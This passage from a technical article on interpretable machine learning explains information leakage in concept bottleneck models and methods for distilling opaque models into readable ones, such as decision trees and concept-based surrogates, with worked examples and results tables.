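*c*₁ = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *c*₂ = *h*₁ − *h*₂,

and call them "striped chest" and "white throat". Half of *c*₁ plus half of *c*₂ is exactly *h*₁, so a linear label predictor with those weights identifies every species. The names contribute nothing.

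The same algebra applies to larger networks. If an embedding contains *d* numbers, *d* random combinations of them almost always preserve all its information, so a linear predictor can do anything with these random "concepts" that it could do with the embedding. Embeddings often have several hundred numbers, and a language model can easily generate several hundred concepts. High accuracy with such a long list is therefore very weak evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

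This is why VLG-CBM limits the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight in a class's score. In the toy example, a limit of one prevents the model from recovering *h*₁, because neither *c*₁ nor *c*₂ reveals it alone. It is also fairer to compare models at the same low limit, such as five concepts per species, than to compare a model that uses five with one that uses five hundred. But a species may need six marks to identify it, and a model limited to five then loses accuracy even though its concepts are sound.

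The limit doesn't prevent leakage within a single concept. The model that separates two striped sparrows has only one effective concept, and each of Margeloiu and colleagues' leaky X-ray models also had only one.

### Measuring leakage

One measure uses accuracy alone. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as

Λ = max(*A*_model − *A*_best, 0),

where *A*_best is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has the true concepts. For the two striped sparrows, Λ is 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points. The paper makes an exception for models with side channels, which can legitimately exceed *A*_best. The measure can also miss leakage, because a model that gains ten points from leaked information and loses ten through badly detected concepts has a Λ of zero.

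Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the information in the concept values directly. Their measures use mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), which is the amount by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. It is zero if the two are unrelated, and one bit if *A* settles a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely. Let *C*ᵢ be the true value of a concept, *Ĉ*ᵢ the encoder's value and *Y* the label. In outline, the two measures are

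concepts-task leakage = average over concepts of *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) − *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*),

interconcept leakage = average over pairs of concepts of *I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Ĉ*ⱼ) − *I*(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ).

In the sparrow example, the true stripe value is always 1, so it gives no information about the species. The encoder's value determines the species, so the concepts-task leakage is one bit. Suppose the model also perfectly detected a second concept, "yellow eyebrow", which only the Savannahs had. The encoder's stripe value would then determine the eyebrow value too, and the interconcept leakage would be one bit.

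Parisini and colleagues report that the two measures strongly predict how models behave under intervention, better than earlier measures do. A connection is expected because a correction replaces the encoder's value with one that lacks the leaked information.

Skirzyński and colleagues calculated both measures for four designs, using one training run of each.

| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
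|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept embeddings (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

ECBM appears to leak the least, but Skirzyński and colleagues explain that it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept values contain little extra information because the model doesn't need them to predict the label. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the prediction depends on the concepts. A high score can also mislead, because the measures count information in the concept values whether or not the label predictor uses it.

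Concept embeddings leak information about the label by design, and Parisini and colleagues found that they also carry unintended information about other concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that embeddings may therefore be less interpretable than ordinary concept bottlenecks. It also argues that the available concepts fundamentally limit any attempt to escape the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

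Leakage can arise even when the list of concepts is complete, if the label predictor is too simple for the task. A linear label predictor can't solve the XOR task from true concept values, for example, but an encoder can get round this by distorting its values:

| Concepts present | Encoder's values | Sum | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0 | Negative |
| First only | 1.0, 0.4 | 1.4 | Positive |
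| Second only | 0.4, 1.0 | 1.4 | Positive |
| Both | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | Negative |

A label predictor that outputs "positive" when the sum exceeds 1.3 is always right, and every concept still rounds to its true value. If a user corrects all the concepts to 0 or 1, the sums become 0, 1, 1 and 2, and only the "neither" case gets the right label. Training doesn't always find such a code, as the strict bottleneck's near-chance score on XOR shows. A more flexible label predictor would remove the need for one, but users would find it harder to read.

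### Remedies and their cost

Engineers can reduce leakage by using hard concepts, which round each score to 0 or 1. Rounding removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, but it also removes the difference between 0.99 and 0.55, which may reflect real uncertainty about a blurred photograph. Makonnen and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that hard concepts still leak, though less. For example, an encoder could mark every song sparrow as having a white throat, whatever the throat's colour, and the label predictor could use that mark to identify the species. The encoder would then be wrong about the throat on some birds, so ordinary tests of concept accuracy are more likely to catch this kind of leakage.

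Independent training changes the label predictor instead. The predictor is trained only on true concept values, so it cannot learn a cut-off at 0.85. Accuracy was only slightly lower than with joint training on Koh and colleagues' X-rays, but about four percentage points lower on their bird photographs.

Preventing leakage lowers accuracy more when concepts are missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) kept only 22 of CUB's 112 concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with the same concepts plus 500 unnamed values identified 73.3%.

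Autoregressive concept models are designed to recover some of the information that hard concepts lose. They predict the concepts in sequence, so each prediction can depend on the earlier ones. Suppose a photograph could equally well show a bird with a striped, pale chest or one with a plain, warm-coloured chest. An encoder that predicts the two concepts separately gives each a probability of 0.5. If the model then draws hard values at random, a quarter of the draws will be striped and warm-coloured, a combination that neither bird has. An autoregressive encoder first draws a value for the stripe, then predicts the colour given that value. When a user corrects the stripe, the model can also update the colour. This preserves relationships between the named concepts but can't represent a feature missing from the list, so designers may also add a side channel, which recovers accuracy but carries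 information that nobody has named.

Other remedies change the training or the connections. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* draws on the information bottleneck, in which a variable should keep everything about its concept (sufficiency) and nothing else (minimality). Rounding is a crude way to pursue minimality. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts which concepts can influence each other and each label, and reports less leakage. If "white throat" has no connection to the song sparrow's score, the encoder can't use it directly to signal that species, though a permitted concept can still carry a hidden signal.

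### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embeddings, argues that incomplete concept lists are normal. Experts can't foresee or label every useful concept, and automatically generated lists have gaps too. The missing information is *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*), which is what the photograph *X* reveals about the label *Y* beyond the true concepts *C*. A variable that contains only a listed concept can't supply this information. Eliminating leakage therefore makes the model less accurate, and Espinosa Zarlenga thinks it doesn't improve the explanation, since the concepts were incomplete anyway.

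He proposes permitting "benign leakage", which has two requirements. The extra part of the representation must hold the missing information, and the information about each concept must be in a known place, where an intervention can change it without disturbing the rest. The striped sparrows show why the second requirement matters. Suppose the encoder represents a Savannah sparrow by (1, 0.9) and a song sparrow by (1, 0.8), where the first number records the stripe and the second holds whatever distinguishes the species. Confirming the stripe sets the first number to 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the model still gives the right answer. If a single number encoded both, setting it to 1 would erase the information that distinguishes the species.

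To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective:

*L*_int = average label error after setting every concept to its true value.

The single-number sparrow model can't reduce this error below 0.69, because its corrected concept is the same for both species, but the model with pairs can reduce it almost to zero. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that if interventions leave the extra part intact and the label predictor is flexible enough, minimising this error is equivalent to preserving as much of the missing information as possible. The proof assumes the concepts are already in known places. He conjectures training tends to put them there because that is the simplest solution.

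In his main experiment, the model with 22 named and 500 unnamed values did not respond to corrections when trained in the usual way. When it was trained with the new term, its accuracy rose as a simulated expert corrected more concepts. It also detected concepts almost as well as the independent bottleneck, ranking a photograph with a given concept above one without it 93.7% of the time, compared with 93.9% for the bottleneck.

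Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the two models' five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, and the model trained without the new term shared only 2.0 with the independent one. He asks why anyone who calls the independent bottleneck interpretable should not also call a leaky model interpretable if it uses the concepts in much the same way. He also objects that the claim "leakage makes models uninterpretable" is unfalsifiable until its supporters say how they would measure interpretability.

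This is a persuasive defence of supplying the missing information openly, but less so of hiding it in named concepts. The 500 unnamed values form a side channel, which Espinosa Zarlenga counts as a kind of leakage. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts, he also applied the new term to a joint model with a single number per concept. Before any corrections, this model became more accurate than the independent bottleneck, but its accuracy dropped when the simulated expert began to correct it, because only the concept values could carry its extra information.

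The comparison of weights is also incomplete. Suppose five named concepts each have a weight of 1 and 500 unnamed values each have a weight of 0.05. The top five weights all belong to named concepts, but the unnamed values together can contribute up to 25 to the score, compared with 5 from the concepts. A better test would measure the unnamed values' total contribution to each prediction.

Passing the intervention test by responding to corrections is not enough either, because another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments shows that a largely opaque network can do it. He trained an ordinary network to predict labels but not concepts. During training, he repeatedly set 22 of its neurons to the true concept values and penalised wrong labels. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the neurons came to track the concepts fairly well even when he didn't set them. He takes this as support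 for his conjecture.

When he claims that strict models explain no more than leaky ones, he confuses explaining why a bird is a Savannah with explaining why the model said "Savannah". If the list is incomplete, a strict model's concepts can't fully explain the bird's species, but they can still fully explain the model's answer, provided that the label predictor is readable and the concept values mean what they should. A leaky model's concepts explain only part of its answer. Makonnen and colleagues also point out that users can no longer read a leaked value as the probability that the concept is present. In the sparrow example, 0.8 doesn't mean that the model is less sure of the stripe.

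### When leakage matters

A birdwatcher who mainly wants the right species may lose nothing from leakage, as long as corrections keep working. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that studying the extra information can be informative. For example, if rounding the stripe concept's score makes accuracy collapse, engineers know that the list of concepts lacks something, and they can look for it by comparing the photographs scored 0.9 with those scored 0.8. If the birds differ in tail length, engineers can add that as a concept.

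Leakage undermines the use of concepts to control what may influence a decision. Suppose a lender may consider an applicant's job security but not their gender, and its model assigns "secure job" a value of 0.9 for men and 0.8 for women whose jobs are equally secure. An auditor who reads the list of concepts will not find gender on it. The model may also be accurate and respond sensibly to many corrections, so the usual evaluations are unlikely to reveal the leakage. The lender needs to test whether the concept values contain information about gender and whether that information affects the decision.

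Useful leakage can become harmful when the data changes. Suppose the encoder gave Savannahs 0.9 and song sparrows 0.8 because the Savannahs in the training photographs stood in brighter light. In a darker field, the model might give every bird 0.8 and label it "song sparrow". If a user confirmed the stripe, every answer would change to "Savannah". Neither the model's concept value nor the user's correction would help identify the bird.

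Vectors or side channels don't remove this danger. A user can correct the named part, but the network still computes the rest from the unfamiliar photograph, and the result may be misleading. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may severely weaken interventions when the data shifts, and that models may learn accidental patterns such as the lighting, which he regards as a general problem of neural networks. In one experiment, on photographs of scenes with about 20 examples per class, he randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed values during training to stop the model memorising examples and make it rely more on its concepts.

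Engineers can switch off an open side channel when a photograph looks unlike the training data, and rely on the named concepts alone. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and the model must have been trained to work without the channel. When the extra information is inside the value of "striped chest" itself, the closest equivalent is to round that value, but then the model can't distinguish these two sparrows.

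## Distilling an opaque model into a simpler one

Engineers can use an accurate but opaque model, the teacher, to train a readable one, the student. AnyBottle, for example, uses a teacher to guide the building of a small bottleneck. Whether distillation improves interpretability depends on what engineers do with the student afterwards.

### Compression, explanation and replacement

One purpose of distillation is compression, which produces a student that takes less compute to run but is usually still opaque. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, traces this practice to 2006 work that trained one small model to match a large ensemble. A 2015 method that trains a small network to match the larger model's logits made the practice popular.

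Distillation can also help explain a network that stays in use. A readable student, such as a decision tree, then serves as a surrogate for the network, and Rudin's objections to surrogates apply. Michael (2021), in *Explainability and the Fourth AI Revolution*, calls such a tree a "twin" of the network and argues that it doesn't explain the mechanism behind the network's predictions. It only gives conditions that a tree can express and that happen to hold in the data.

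Only replacing the network with the tree removes the faithfulness problem, because the tree's branches then produce the answer. If a bank refuses a loan and cites "more than two missed payments" from the tree's path, it is describing the rule it actually used. Like AnyBottle's bottlenecks, the tree can still inherit faults from the model it was trained on. If the network treated some applicants unfairly, a tree trained on its outputs will probably do so too, although an auditor can read the tree.

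### What a teacher adds to the data

A bank that wants to deploy a readable model could train a decision tree directly on its records. Training the tree on the outputs of an opaque model, called the teacher, can help because those outputs contain more information than ordinary labels and the teacher can label as many cases as the engineers want.

Suppose that 60% of sparrows with a certain set of marks are Savannahs. Each label gives only one species, so a model trained on labels would need about 100 such birds to estimate that share with a standard error of five percentage points. A good teacher model outputs 0.6 for a single such bird. With more than two classes, the output also shows which classes resemble each other. For a hastily written digit labeled "3", a teacher might give 0.70 to "3", 0.25 to "8" and very little to the other digits.

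Extra cases matter especially for trees, because each question divides the data. If a tree splits 1,000 cases evenly at each of eight levels, about four cases reach each leaf, which is too few for a reliable prediction. Engineers can collect unlabelled cases or invent new ones, and have the teacher label them. But the teacher's outputs may be partly arbitrary on invented cases that don't resemble real ones, as they are on LIME's altered photographs.

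### Growing a tree from a network

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's TREPAN (1996) grows a decision tree by querying a trained network. It first replaces the labels in the training data with the network's outputs. It then repeatedly splits the leaf where a split could most improve the tree's fidelity to the network. For example, a leaf that receives 30% of cases and agrees with the network on 90% of them disagrees on 3% of all cases. A leaf that receives 10% of cases and agrees on 60% of them disagrees on 4% of all cases, so TREPAN splits that one first.

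Before choosing a test for a leaf, TREPAN checks how many cases reach it. If there are too few, it generates more from a statistical model of the features, keeping only values that satisfy the earlier tests on the path, and the network labels them. A test can also combine conditions, such as requiring at least two of three to hold. TREPAN stops when nearly all the cases in each leaf have the same label or the tree reaches a size limit. It uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it would work with any other classifier in the network's place.

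Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a tree whose questions have graded answers. At each branching point, the tree multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results with a constant. If *w* is the list of weights and *b* the constant, the probability of going right for an input *x* is

*p*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*β*(*w* · *x* + *b*))),

where a larger *β* makes the choice more decisive. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities.

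The graded answers let a program adjust the whole tree at once by gradient descent, instead of choosing one question at a time. For each example, the program computes every leaf's error against a target that combines the true label with the teacher's output, then weights each error by the probability of reaching that leaf. Training also penalizes the tree when a branching point doesn't send about half of the examples each way. Without this penalty, training tended to get stuck with nearly all the examples going down one side.

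The table gives the percentage of test cases each model classified correctly. The trees had eight levels of questions, or nine for the letters.

| Task | Tree trained on the data alone | Distilled tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45 | 96.76 | 99.21 |
| Printed letters, from numerical attributes | 78.0 | 81.0 | 95.9 |
| Outcome of a Connect 4 game | 78.63 | 80.60 | – |

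On digits, distillation closed about half of the gap between the tree and the teacher, but the distilled tree still made four times as many mistakes as the teacher. On letters, it closed only about a sixth of the gap. Better labels can help a tree make good use of its structure, but they don't let a tree of the same size represent anything more complicated.

Frosst and Hinton meant the tree to replace the network, and they took the tree's prediction from its single most probable leaf. Averaging all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but explaining a prediction would have required every branching point in the tree. Even the single path is harder to read than a path in an ordinary tree. Each branching point has a weight for each of the 784 pixels in a digit image, so a path through eight of them involves more than 6,000 weights, which people have to view as pictures. Some of these pictures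 make sense, such as one from a smaller tree where the choice between 3 and 8 depends on ink in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. When a branching point must separate many digits at once, its picture may not look like anything a person could name.

### Trees that choose actions

When a model controls something, such as a game character, its actions affect which situations come next. A student trained only on situations its teacher encountered may make a small mistake, reach a situation unlike those in its training data and then do much worse. If the student has an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each step, it has about a 13% chance of completing 200 steps without one.

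VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, extracts decision trees from agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It first trains a tree to imitate the agent's choices. It then runs the tree, records the situations that arise, adds the action the agent would choose in each to the training data and trains a new tree. After several rounds, it keeps the tree that earns the most reward.

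VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a mistake would be costly. The teacher estimates the total future reward after each possible action, and the weight of a situation *s* is

weight(*s*) = (reward after the best action) − (reward after the worst action).

Suppose the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. While the pole is upright, the best and worst moves might lead to rewards of 100 and 98, so the weight is 2. When the pole is about to fall, they might lead to 100 and 10, so the weight is 90. Plain fidelity counts disagreements in both situations equally. A tree that agreed with its teacher 99% of the time could still drop the pole in every run if the other 1% were moments when the pole was about to fall.

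Small trees are also easier to verify than networks. Bastani and colleagues proved that one of their trees never loses a toy version of Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced. These proofs don't cover the networks the trees were distilled from, so they are useful only if the trees replace the networks.

A simple model can also be trained without a teacher, so there is no teacher's reasoning to lose. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains a soft tree directly by reinforcement learning, in place of the neural network that would normally choose the actions. Engineers then freeze the tree so that each question has a definite answer, and prune unnecessary branches. The questions still involve weighted sums, however, and if other network layers process the inputs first, people need a separate method to find out what the tree's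 inputs mean.

### When a network can become a tree

Many networks have no small decision tree that matches them. Boix-Adserà argues that useful distillation into a simpler model depends on the trained network having some structure, and studies one such structure, the linear representation property. Suppose a sparrow classifier behaves like a tree that first checks for a striped chest and then for a white throat. One condition on a path through this tree is "striped chest and white throat". The network has the property if, for every such condition, a fixed weighted sum of its activations equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't, and the weights aren't too large.

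Boix-Adserà proves that if a network has this property and behaves exactly like a small decision tree, an algorithm can efficiently find an equivalent tree. If all combinations of yes-or-no inputs are equally likely, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and the size of the tree. For other distributions, the bound on the running time includes a factor that can double with each extra level of the tree. The method worked in experiments on networks trained to imitate decision trees, which supports the theory, but those networks are much easier cases than a network trained on photographs.

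Unlike TREPAN, this algorithm uses the network's activations as well as its outputs. The tree therefore consists of conditions that the network represents internally. As with any probe, though, finding a condition in the activations doesn't prove that the network uses it.

Boix-Adserà also shows that distillation can require little data. If every possible teacher has a student that can match it as closely as desired, the number of cases needed to keep the error to at most *ε*, with a probability of failure *δ*, is proportional to log(1/*δ*)/*ε*. For an error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, that expression is about 300. The theorem doesn't provide a fast way to find the student, and readable students usually can't match their teachers perfectly. When they can't, finding the best student can take far more data, and in some settings no finite amount is enough.

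Repeated distillations of the same model may also produce different students. Earlier studies that Boix-Adserà cites found that it took a large amount of data to get the same student consistently. This is a serious problem when the student is meant to explain the original model, since two analysts could draw different samples from the same bank's records and get trees that lead them to different explanations of the same network's decisions. It matters less when the student replaces the model, because the bank uses only one tree and can explain its decisions with that tree.

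Distilling a whole language model into a readable tree looks hopeless. A tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions has about a million leaves, which is too many for anyone to read, yet it can produce only a million different sets of next-word probabilities. Distillation is more promising for a narrow task. A language model could label thousands of messages as spam or not, and engineers could fit a short tree to those labels using features such as "contains a link" or "mentions a password". The tree would replace the language model only for that task, and it would fail on messages that its features can't tell apart, such as one that asks for a password and one that warns the reader never to give one away.

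### Agreement, accuracy and reasons

Fidelity differs from accuracy in that it measures agreement with the teacher instead of the truth. Boix-Adserà defines a student's error as the probability that its output differs from the teacher's, so a student that always matches the teacher, even when the teacher is wrong, has zero error.

Suppose a teacher answers 1,000 yes-or-no cases and is right in 900. The student agrees with it in 920, so its fidelity is 92%. The student's accuracy depends on which 80 cases they disagree on. Because there are only two possible answers, each disagreement either corrects a teacher's mistake or introduces a new one.

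| Disagreements where the teacher is right | Disagreements where the teacher is wrong | Cases the student gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 900 − 80 = 820 |
| 72 | 8 | 900 − 72 + 8 = 836 |
| 0 | 80 | 900 + 80 = 980 |

The student's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 82% to 98%. The middle row assumes that the student disagrees with the teacher equally often when the teacher is right and when it is wrong. A student can be more accurate than its teacher, for example if the teacher has learned chance patterns in the training data that a small tree can't reproduce. Engineers who plan to replace the teacher should measure the student's accuracy directly instead of inferring it from fidelity.

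When a surrogate is less accurate than the original model, the gap in accuracy limits how faithful it can be. For example, if a network is right in 84% of cases and a tree in 80%, they must disagree in at least 4% of cases. In those cases, the tree's explanation is for an answer that the network didn't give.

Even if two models agree on every prediction, they may rely on different features. Suppose a network has learned to recognise Savannah sparrows by the grass, in a collection of photos where grass and striped chests always appear together. Engineers distil it into a tree whose only inputs are the birds' visible marks, and the tree classifies by stripes. The tree has 100% fidelity on the collection, but it explains the network incorrectly. No tree with those inputs could have explained it correctly, because grass wasn't one of them.

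The tree would hide the network's dependence on the background if it were used as a surrogate. If it replaced the network, it would correctly classify a striped Savannah photographed among reeds and accurately show how it did so.

### Surrogates made of concepts

Some columns in a company's data mean little to the people who review its decisions, so a tree that splits on those columns may not help them. *ConceptDistil* instead explains a model using concepts that its users already know. Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022) developed it at Feedzai, a company that detects financial fraud. They chose a surrogate because a self-explaining concept model performed worse on an online retailer's transactions. When each model was allowed to flag 5% of legitimate purchases, the concept model caught 60.6% of the fraud, compared with 68.3% for boosted trees.

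ConceptDistil has a network that estimates the probability *ĉ*ᵢ of each concept, and another that computes weights *α*ᵢ from the original input. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The surrogate's estimate of the teacher's fraud score is

*ŷ* = Σ *α*ᵢ*ĉ*ᵢ.

Training minimises *λ* times the error in imitating the teacher plus (1 − *λ*) times the error in predicting the concepts. Fraud analysts labelled the concepts in a small sample, and other models trained on that sample estimated labels for the rest.

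Bento and colleagues measure fidelity as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the two models' scores, so 91% means that the scores differ by nine percentage points on average, not that the models agree in 91% of cases. The best student that used concepts reached 91.4% for the boosted trees and 97.1% for a neural network. Students that didn't have to use concepts reached 93.3% and 98.4%, so requiring concepts lowered fidelity by between one and two percentage points.

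But these scores don't show that the concepts explain the teacher. Suppose two concepts have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a fraud score of 0.70, while weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give 0.30. The surrogate can therefore give very different scores to two purchases with the same concept probabilities, because the weights can carry information from the original input that no concept describes. The weights are also positive, so if they are held fixed, a higher value for a concept that suggests a purchase is legitimate raises the fraud score.

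*DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) connects the concepts in a causal graph, so one concept can affect others as well as the score. Experts can draw the graph, or an algorithm can estimate it from data. For each case, a network supplies the part of each concept's value that the other concepts don't explain, and the surrogate works through the graph from causes to effects. A user can switch a concept on or off and see how the estimated score changes.

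In the "global" version, each arrow in the graph has one fixed weight. In the "local" version, a network computes new weights for every case, with the teacher's score as an input. The table gives the fidelity, measured as in ConceptDistil, of surrogates for two neural networks, one that identifies warblers in the CUB photographs and one that detects fraud.

| Surrogate | Warblers | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
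| Ordinary network without concepts | 96.3% | 97.9% |
| Concept bottleneck | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| DiConStruct, global | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| DiConStruct, local | 98.8% | 99.3% |

The local version has higher fidelity than even the network without concepts, and Moreira and colleagues attribute this to its use of the teacher's score. Its fidelity is therefore almost worthless as evidence about the concepts. Each concept contributes its logit multiplied by a weight that may depend on the teacher's score. If a concept's logit is 2 and the network sets the weight to half the logit of the teacher's score, the product reproduces that score exactly, even if the concept is irrelevant.

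The global results are more informative, but 94.3% is less impressive than it sounds because only 12.6% of the birds are warblers. If the teacher gave 1 to that share of photographs and 0 to the rest, a surrogate that always output 0 would score 87.4%. The causal graph is also limited, because switching a concept changes the surrogate's calculation, not the teacher's. Testing whether the teacher responds to wing colour still requires changing the wing in the photograph or intervening inside the teacher. Moreira and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume a complete list of concepts, which may not exist for many tasks.

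### Leaving the hard cases to an opaque model

A student model can also replace only part of its teacher. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023) distils an image classifier into several interpretable experts that each handle some of the images, and leaves the remaining images to an opaque network.

The method first extracts concepts from the classifier's activations. A small neural network, the selector, then uses those concepts to choose which photographs the first expert handles. The expert uses logical rules, such as a combination of belly pattern and leg colour that indicates a bay-breasted warbler. It is trained to match the classifier on its share of the photographs, which must be above a set minimum. A new opaque network learns what the expert left unexplained, and the process repeats with this network in place of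 the original classifier. It stops when the experts cover at least 90% of the cases or the remaining network becomes too inaccurate.

Different experts can recognise the same species by different marks. For example, grey legs appear only in one expert's rules for the bay-breasted warbler, and a multicoloured back only in another's. A single set of rules would have to fit every photograph of the species.

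| Images (type of teacher) | Teacher, all cases | Experts, cases they cover | Coverage | Experts and opaque remainder, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (ResNet) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 90% | 0.84 |
| Birds (vision transformer) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Animals (vision transformer) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions (Inception) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.92 |
| Chest X-rays (DenseNet) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.86 |

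The figures for birds and animals are accuracies. Those for the medical images are the probability that the model ranks a positive case above a negative one. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts don't compromise the teacher's performance, but this compares the experts on the cases they cover with the teacher on all cases. Comparing the second column with the last is fairer, and shows a loss of two to five percentage points.

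The cases left over are the hardest ones. Judging from the figures for the birds in the first row, the opaque remainder is right only about two-thirds of the time, and Ghosh and colleagues found that the original teacher also does badly on such cases. The division is still useful because the user knows which photographs have no readable rule and can send them to a person, whereas a hybrid model whose side channel affects every prediction never gives a complete explanation. But the user can't see why the selector chose a particular expert or how the network detected the concepts.

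Ghosh and colleagues also used the rules to repair a teacher, a classifier trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the type of bird. It was right on 96% of waterbirds shown on water but only 67% of those shown on land. An expert's rule for one misclassified waterbird included "forest", which suggested that the classifier was relying on the background. After they retrained the classifier to remove information about the background and distilled it again, the experts' accuracy was between 89% and 91% in both settings, which confirmed the fault.

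### Training the opaque model to match a readable one

Distillation normally makes a simple model imitate a complicated one. Acun and Nasraoui, in *In-Training Explainability Frameworks*, reverse this. In their "pre hoc" method, engineers first train a readable model *g*, then train an opaque model *f* to predict the labels while staying close to *g*. The training program minimises

(label error of *f*) + *λ* × *D*(*f*, *g*) + (penalty on large weights in *f*).

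*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If *p* and *q* are the two models' probabilities and *m* is their average, then

*D* = ½ KL(*p*‖*m*) + ½ KL(*q*‖*m*),

where KL(*p*‖*m*) is the average of log(*p*/*m*), weighted by *p*. *D* is 0 when the models agree exactly and can't exceed about 0.69. If the readable model gives a loan applicant a 60% chance of repaying and the opaque model gives 90%, *D* is about 0.06.

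The "co hoc" method trains both models at the same time. The loss also includes the label error of *g*, so the readable model can move towards the opaque one as well.

Acun and Nasraoui tested both methods on two collections of film ratings and on the FICO credit data. The readable model was a sparse logistic regression, and the opaque one was a factorization machine, which learns hidden numbers that describe how features interact. The first figure in each cell is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The figure in brackets is fidelity, measured here as the AUC with the readable model's outputs in place of the true labels, not as the share of cases on which the models agree.

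| Model | 100,000 film ratings | 1 million film ratings | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model alone | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.762 |
| Opaque model, ordinary training | 0.778 (0.829) | 0.808 (0.888) | 0.770 (0.773) |
| Opaque model, pre hoc | 0.780 (0.909) | 0.803 (0.940) | 0.770 (0.845) |
| Opaque model, co hoc | 0.782 (0.919) | 0.804 (0.948) | 0.774 (0.857) |

Fidelity rose considerably while the AUC hardly changed, but these results use a *λ* chosen separately for each dataset. On the million film ratings, raising *λ* to 1 in the pre hoc method increased fidelity to 0.986 and lowered the AUC to 0.790. The opaque model's lead in AUC over the readable one fell from about 0.020 to 0.001. This is expected because an opaque model can be more accurate than a readable one only if their predictions differ somewhere. If *λ* is large enough to remove nearly all of these differences, the engineers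 might as well use the readable model.

The opaque model doesn't become interpretable at any value of *λ*, because the readable model plays no part in computing the opaque model's predictions. The loss compares only the models' outputs, so it wouldn't penalise an opaque model for recognising grass while the readable one recognised stripes, provided grass and stripes always appeared together. Acun and Nasraoui say that their method aligns the opaque model's global logic with the readable model's reasoning, but their measurements show only that the opaque model's outputs become easier to approximate.

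That can still help an institution that has to keep an opaque model, because its surrogate will be wrong less often. The case is weaker for the credit data, where ordinary training gave the opaque model a lead of less than 0.01. Acun and Nasraoui also report that co hoc training makes the readable model more accurate, so a lender could deploy that model and discard the opaque one.

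## Language models built to be interpretable

A short decision tree can replace a language model that only sorts spam, but not one that writes text. To make models that write text interpretable, researchers have had to change the models themselves. Some add a layer of named concepts just before the output. Others remove enough of the network's connections that people can trace the rest, and don't name any concepts in advance.

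### Why generating text is harder than classifying it

The sparrow model uses six concepts to choose between two species, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, or about 100,000 for Guide Labs' Steerling-8B. A linear label predictor connecting the 33,000 concepts in the Atlas library to Steerling-8B's vocabulary would have 3.3 billion weights, too many for anyone to read.

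Writing a complete list of concepts is also much harder. A sentence about an injured goalkeeper concerns sport and medicine and has a certain tone, but its next word also depends on grammar and on names from earlier in the passage. A strict bottleneck whose only concepts were "sport" and "formal tone" would have to predict the same next word after "the" as after "the goalkeeper".

Labels are also less exact for text than for images. A photograph of a sparrow shows one species, while a passage can continue in many acceptable ways. A concept such as "sport" usually applies to a whole phrase or paragraph, so its label seldom shows which tokens express it.

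Gao and colleagues' survey describes two earlier designs that don't need a list of concepts. A Backpack language model (2023) gives each word several fixed "sense vectors". For "bank", one might relate to money and another to rivers. The model weights these vectors according to the context and adds them up to predict the next token. People can read what each vector contributes, but an ordinary opaque network chooses the weights. Codebook features (2024) replace a network's activations with a combination of a few vectors from a learned codebook, so that each internal state becomes a short list of codes. People have to study a code to find out what it represents, and researchers have tested the method only on fairly small models and a few tasks.

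### Concept bottleneck large language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds named concepts to language models that classify text and to language models that generate it.

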